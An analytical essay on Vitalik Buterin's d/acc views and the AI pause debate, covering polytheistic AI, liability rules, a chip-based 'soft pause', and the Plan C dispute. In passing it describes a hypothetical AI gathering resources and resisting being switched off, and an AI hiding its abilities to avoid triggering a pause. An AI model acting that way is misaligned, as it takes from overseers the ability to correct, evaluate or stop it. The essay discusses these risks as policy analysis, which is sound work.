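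### Dropping one element at a time

In the January 2025 sequel, Buterin defined d/acc as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", in the wording that Haig, in *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, reproduced. Buterin then tested the definition by removing one element at a time:

- **Without defence**, it is e/acc with decentralization added: no single group rules, but disaster is always possible, and a self-appointed protector may take over for good.
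- **Without decentralization**, the authority meant to keep everyone safe can itself become the danger, as he thinks health authorities sometimes did during Covid.
- **Without acceleration**, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

The test shows why he wants all three, but it helps less when two of them conflict, as they do over a head start for maintainers. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a LessWrong post, restates the scheme as two scales, one from technology that needs a big group to technology a small group can use, and the other from offence to defence. An engineered virus would score well on the first scale and terribly on the second, and a nationwide missile shield would score roughly the reverse. Buterin can easily reject the virus, but he has no rule for how much central control a good enough shield would justify.

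Buterin's d/acc also depends on people continuing to care about it. Engineers must keep choosing defensive projects when others pay better, and investors must keep letting them. That culture could fade within a generation, leaving its tools to people with other priorities. Buterin can reply that some defences outlast the culture that built them. A vaccine recipe still works after the culture fades, and so does a well-designed cipher until somebody breaks it. But new threats need new defences, which somebody has to want to build. An accelerationist would expect competition to weaken such a culture, and Buterin's own distrust of the profit motive gives him reason to worry about this too.

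### A balance among many AIs

One decentralized way to handle superintelligence is for many companies and people to develop AIs of similar strength, which would keep one another in check. Opponents of a single global AI project tend to prefer this approach, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI". He thinks it is unstable, even though he dislikes small boards with large powers.

His first reason comes from Ethereum. People who help run the network can choose among several independently written programs. If most of them use the same program, an error in it can become an error in the whole network, so the community tries to keep any one program below half. The share running Prysm, the most popular, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45. Buterin stresses that this took deliberate effort and social pressure, and that the market did not bring it about automatically. Ethereum's participants also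 shared a strong interest in the outcome because they all depended on the same network, whereas rival AI companies have much less reason to hold back for one another's sake.

His second reason is that a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself. How much this matters depends on how fast each improvement leads to the next. Suppose one AI starts 10 per cent ahead of another. If each improves at a rate proportional to its ability, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead, but if the rate is proportional to the square of its ability, the lead widens without limit. In that case, by the time the weaker AI is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the stronger one is eleven times as capable as the weaker. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and rivals could also catch up by copying. Buterin fears something like the second case, and adds that no force could restore the balance once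 AIs are more powerful than people. He also thinks that even a stable balance would leave humans as pets.

At the end of 2026 no company seems to have pulled far ahead of the others. In early December Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was intelligent enough but had become less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. This looks fairly polytheistic, but it is weak evidence against Buterin's prediction, which concerns AIs that improve themselves without much human help. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. If progress speeds up, a gap of a few months will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now.

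Buterin doubts that a balance of power would be stable, but he still does not favour a single winner. At the end of November 2026 he was arguing with the blogger Scott Alexander over "Plan C", which EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes as a plan for safety-minded laboratories to get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin replied that the race could make even those laboratories distrust one another. He asked for wider access to open-weight models and for splitting up the weights (trained parameters) of other models. Four days later, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported that he also wanted cryptographic checks and international oversight. These measures would keep power spread out for longer but would not remove the instability he described in 2023. Wider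 access would also help attackers, at least while defenders are behind on repairs.

### Buterin and Verdon in March 2026

Buterin debated e/acc's co-founder Guillaume Verdon, who by then was appearing under his own name, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a 98-minute podcast episode released on 25 March. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. Almost four years after the founders' notes, the conversation still began with physics, and it included more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization.

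The show's central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration, which Verdon and Buterin had both already answered in print. In his notes, Verdon treats civilization as too complex for anyone to direct, so he thinks it should be left to adapt. Buterin's ozone example counts against the broadest form of that claim, because governments chose a direction and it worked. The example does not settle the matter for AI, where companies are racing one another and governments would have to act sooner, on less evidence.

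d/acc and e/acc share a concern about concentrated power. Verdon and bayeslord warned in 2022 that a hierarchy fails when corruption reaches the top, and Buterin fears that AI could let a tiny elite keep a whole country under its control. Verdon and bayeslord's remedy is free competition, which Buterin does not trust to prevent monopoly.

a16z crypto gave about 18 minutes to open source, open hardware and local intelligence, meaning AI that runs on a person's own machine. This is the most natural common ground between the two philosophies. An accelerationist can value open technology because it lets more people experiment, and Buterin values it because its users need not trust a company. They could support many of the same projects without agreeing about where those projects should lead. Verdon's company, Extropic, also gives him a commercial interest in the hardware.

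The discussion of whether to slow AI down took about eight minutes, and the written positions on this question leave little room for compromise. The 2022 notes call holding civilization in its present state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Buterin also rejects stagnation, but in 2025 he proposed a standing ability to cut the world's AI computing power sharply for a year or two. Someone who thinks the process adapts best when left alone would see that ability as the top-down control the notes warn against, even if nobody ever used it.

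## What Buterin accepted and rejected in the case for pausing AI

### How almost any goal could lead to extinction

Buterin accepts pause advocates' main argument, that a superintelligence could kill everyone. In his 2023 essay, he explains the danger by instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems, for example, would prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. It therefore has reason to gather resources and remove threats, and so does an AI with almost any other goal. The Earth contains plenty of resources, and humans are a predictable threat. Developers could try to give the AI a goal of protecting people, but Buterin says nobody knows how to make that goal hold up in unexpected situations.

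He is also wary of the argument because it depends on many speculative steps. Five independent steps, each 63 per cent likely, have about a one-in-ten chance of all happening, which is close to his own estimate of the danger. He takes the argument seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, though this is modest support, since critics have had no superintelligence to test it on. But a one-in-ten chance of extinction would still be a good reason to pause, so Buterin needs other grounds for not joining the pause advocates.

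### Boards, licences and a world consortium

Buterin's main worry is who would be in charge. He describes OpenAI's non-profit board as a well-meant check on a company that might endanger the world, but calls its attempt to fire Altman an "abject failure". The directors acted on secret information and would not explain themselves until the staff revolted and formed something like a union to support the billionaire chief executive. He concludes that far too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and rely on them to use it wisely.

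The affair supports only part of that conclusion. That revolt defeated the board within days, so the board's secret power turned out to be rather weak. The affair also provides little evidence about a public regulator that has to publish its reasons and answer to courts.

Buterin's larger fear is of an institution that nobody can leave. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a forum post about one of his interviews, quotes him calling an all-powerful organization a "big brother from which There Is No Escape". He thinks that if a proposed "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC, succeeded in building superintelligence, it would naturally become a minimal world government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental work.) He has a similar worry about a "pivotal act", a single action that an AI is built to perform to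 make the world permanently safer, because whoever chose the action would be choosing for everyone. Licensing is milder, but it would also leave powerful AI to fewer developers, and Buterin thinks such rules might make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely.

Buterin thinks AI could make tyranny permanent because it removes an old limit on rulers. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that even a despot cannot watch everyone. Modern transport has made distance less of an obstacle, and AI could do the watching. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or more than 200,000 for each employee, and he fears that a political elite of the same size could control a country with similar tools. The police could let a protest go ahead and use AI to find the participants afterwards. An army of robots would obey orders that human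 soldiers might refuse.

Buterin's fear of tyranny is a strong reason not to give one organization a superintelligence. It is a weaker reason to oppose a pause, because inspectors would not need a superintelligence to check that nobody is training one. The surveillance tools are also coming without a pause, and an AI race would bring them sooner. A pause advocate can therefore share Buterin's fear and count it as another reason to slow down.

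### Nine small polls

As evidence that the public shares his distrust, Buterin cites polls he ran in November 2023. He asked people whether, if a technology were too dangerous to leave open to everyone, they would rather let a single group have it ten years early or delay it by ten years for everyone. On each of three platforms, he ran separate polls with a corporation, a government and a multinational body as the single group. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

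Buterin admits that each poll was small but says the uniform result makes up for it. Uniformity does make random error a less likely explanation, since delay would win all nine polls only once in 512 tries if opinion were evenly divided and the polls were independent. But a bias shared by all nine polls could also produce a uniform result. The respondents chose to answer, and many presumably followed Buterin, who co-founded a network meant to avoid central authorities, so they may have been more opposed to centralized control than most people.

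The question also left out anyone who wanted no restriction, and it presented a ten-year delay as something that would happen without enforcement. The polls can show that people in Buterin's circles dislike an AI monopoly whoever holds it, but not what the wider public would accept.

Taken at face value, the result helps pause advocates more than it helps Buterin, since the winning option was a delay twenty times as long as the one in the March 2023 letter. He noticed this, and near the end of the essay he asks whether it might be more popular to ban "extremely advanced AI research outright", perhaps with exceptions for biomedical AI, and to require open source for whatever remained legal. This would go further than most licensing schemes, but he does not recommend it. Elsewhere he says that only a world government able to catch every small group with a few graphics chips could prevent superintelligence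 for good, which implies that a ban could at most delay it.

### Telling developers to stop

Buterin also thinks "you should just stop" is a poor message for people who build things, whereas d/acc at least gives them something to build. Effective accelerationists tell AI developers that they are already heroes. The safety movement offered them alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), which he said had little funding.

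This is good advice about persuasion, but it is not relevant to whether stopping is right. Someone who asks a factory to stop poisoning a river does not first have to find the factory another product. If developers ignore a correct warning because it is discouraging, that is a reason to present it better.

His argument about cheats, from the sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), is more substantial. He thinks that without a totalitarian enforcer, some people will find deniable ways to keep advancing. He allows that restraint can work for a while, as with nuclear non-proliferation. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and most pause advocates would gladly accept a pause half as long. AI may be harder to police because software is easy to copy, although the largest data centres are hard to hide. The argument from cheating is therefore much stronger against permanent stagnation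 than against a delay of a few years.

### From Photoshop to uploaded minds

Buterin's own approach starts with using AI as a tool. Most image generators in 2023 took one instruction from a person and did the rest. He preferred something more like Photoshop, where the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He also liked the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's work into separate parts, such as making plans and carrying them out, with people giving feedback in between. He expects human involvement at every step to be safer because it gives an AI less chance to do something nobody wants.

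Buterin does not think tools will be enough. He says somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, and no group of people using tools by hand will be able to keep up. The next step would be brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the time people and machines take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically and finally upload their minds to computers, so that humans would be part of the superintelligence rather than its pets.

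But a faster connection does not make the person using it think faster. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as its human partner, a decision that takes the human ten seconds is like a wait of almost three hours for the AI. Competitors who skipped the human would save that time at every step. Buterin himself raises this objection to *Star Trek*, and it applies equally to humans with implants. Only an upload or a drastically altered brain could keep up, so the plan depends on its most speculative stage.

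Timing is also a problem, because AI may become superintelligent long before surgeons can safely connect it to healthy brains. Buterin acknowledges that merging may be irreversible, could give powerful people a further advantage, and would involve machines that read and write to human minds, so he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work. Open code would let outsiders look for flaws, but a flaw they missed could do much more harm in an implant than in a phone.

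He was still defending the first stage in February 2026. In a post on X, reproduced in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he told the developer of an AI agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. A longer distance means an AI does more before a person checks it. Safety writers who share this concern may still doubt his remedy. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers plans to let AIs take charge and finds every alternative worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

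### If there are only a few years

Buterin said the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from the AI safety community. If strong AI were fifty years away, these critics argued, people could first build vaccines, secure software and perhaps brain implants. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, there isn't enough time to build them, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. In January 2025, Buterin conceded that he had offered no specific way to do this, "beyond vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". He then asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

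Buterin began with what had gone wrong with SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with the many critics who said it threatened open source, but he thought it was too closely tied to the technology of the time. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, soon came close to the best models at a reported training cost of $6 million, well below the bill's threshold. He also thought that the people most likely to cause a catastrophe were in the military, which governments would exempt from their own rules.

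His first proposal was legal liability, which does not depend on how developers train a model. He considered four groups who might have to pay for the damage an AI does:

- **Users** decide what the AI does, so making them liable would favour tools that stay under human control. Some are too poor to pay for a disaster, but Buterin notes that the average customer is not, and that customers would demand safer products.
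- **Deployers** offer AI as a service. They usually have more money than users and can control access.
- **Developers** build the model and strongly influence how safe it is. With open-source models, though, somebody else may have removed the safeguards.
- **Owners of equipment that an AI takes over** could be liable too, for example a laboratory whose machines a rogue AI uses to make a virus. This would punish some victims of hacking, but it would give everyone a reason to secure their systems.

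Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. If a company worth $1 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Insurance could narrow this gap, but nobody could sue after an extinction.

### A chip that needs three signatures

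Buterin kept his second proposal, the soft pause, for the case where liability was too weak. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

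The signatures would be the same for every machine, so nobody could switch on one without switching on all the others. This answers much of Buterin's worry about central control. Each body could stop everybody, including itself, but could not exempt a favourite company or army. Each would still have a veto over a large industry, and might use it to bargain. The machines could also stop by accident, which would happen once or twice a year if each body failed to sign in 1 per cent of weeks.

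With a 90 per cent cut in computing power, a training run that normally takes 30 days would take 300, and with a 99 per cent cut it would take more than eight years. Training would be harder still in practice, because much of the remaining computing power would be scattered across consumer devices. But researchers could keep improving their methods. If they halved the computing needed for a given result each year, the tenth left by a 90 per cent cut would do the work of four-tenths after two years. Buterin thinks the extra time would be well worth having because a year of "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency, though he gives no evidence for that ratio.

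Buterin's plan has a timing problem that he does not discuss. Machines already in use do not have the chip, and companies would need years to replace them. The soft pause would therefore be least ready if timelines are short, which is the case he designed it for. Governments would have to agree to it well before they were frightened enough to use it.

Buterin calls both of his proposals temporary stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. Progress may be slower than that. If the supercomputer is 10,000 times as powerful as the laptop, hardware and software together would have to improve more than sixfold every year. Slower progress would make the pause more useful, because the danger would stay in large data centres for longer. Either way, he wants people to use the time to work on the defensive technologies from his first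 essay.

### Bernie Sanders and the data centres

In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. According to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, Buterin replied on 17 December that it would be better to prepare a "pause button" for later, along the lines of his soft pause. He was disagreeing with Sanders about method more than defending the industry. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he supported treating very large clusters differently from consumer hardware.

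The two measures do different things. A building moratorium leaves every existing data centre running, so it would not help much in an emergency, and an American one would not apply in other countries. But it could start at once, without new chips or a treaty. Sanders kept pursuing the idea, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for an immediate federal moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, presented it as a way to let democracy catch up.

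By December 2026 an interviewer had put it to Sanders that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much, according to *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026). Buterin would face the same question. He is right that merely having a pause button would do developers little harm, but pressing it would shut down most of the industry in a week, and the more the economy depends on AI, the harder it will be for anyone to withhold a signature.

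That makes it important to agree beforehand on when to press it, which Buterin discussed in July. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would arrive only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Two days later, Buterin posted on X about the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence before 2040 and people who regard AI as one more technology. *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reported that he did not know which side was right and was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it. He still feared leaving control to a few governments or large companies.

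Buterin suggested that the two sides agree in advance on which signs of serious danger would trigger a pause, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. This is a sensible way to get sceptics to commit to a pause they do not expect to need. But a crisis would come late, and if an AI was hiding its abilities, there might be no earlier warning. Testing models' abilities before release would provide a better trigger, provided both sides trusted the tests.

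### "Plan C"

In the autumn of 2026 Buterin argued against people who worry about AI as much as pause advocates do. Scott Alexander had criticized SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people at AI companies who think their work could end the world should quit and tell the public why. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But Alexander also wanted to keep room for a Plan C in case it fails.

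Buterin (2026) summarized Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously race ahead of those that do not. When AI is about to become dangerous, the leading companies pause together and work on making one system as safe as possible, then release it at the last moment before the others catch up. In Buterin's summary, the pause covers only the leading companies and their rivals keep working throughout, although EconoTimes described it as a worldwide halt.

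Buterin's objection is mainly moral and draws on Alexander's own earlier argument that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods like violence that work equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any company can believe that it is the good one and must get ahead, and if they all do, the result is a race. He had made a similar objection in January 2025 to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that America win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

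He goes too far when he says Plan C amounts to "basically the exact same thing" as openly seeking American dominance, because it includes a period of safety work. But the plan puts racing first and restraint later, when restraint would mean giving up the most. If the leading company is six months ahead when the danger arrives, it has at most six months to make its system safe, and racing to gain that lead makes the danger arrive sooner. Alexander could answer that six months is better than none, which is true if the careless companies would have reached the same point just as soon without the race.

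Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an alternative to quitting or racing. One leading company would stop work on more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. This would let the company test others' willingness to pause without giving up its lead for good.

Buterin's own proposal for splitting up model weights is a "transparent sandbox" in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold a part, EconoTimes reported. In 2023 he had complained that the safety movement told developers to stop without giving them anything else to do. In 2026 he told workers who think their project is too dangerous that they could quit, and he listed SURA and moving to work of purely social benefit among their options.
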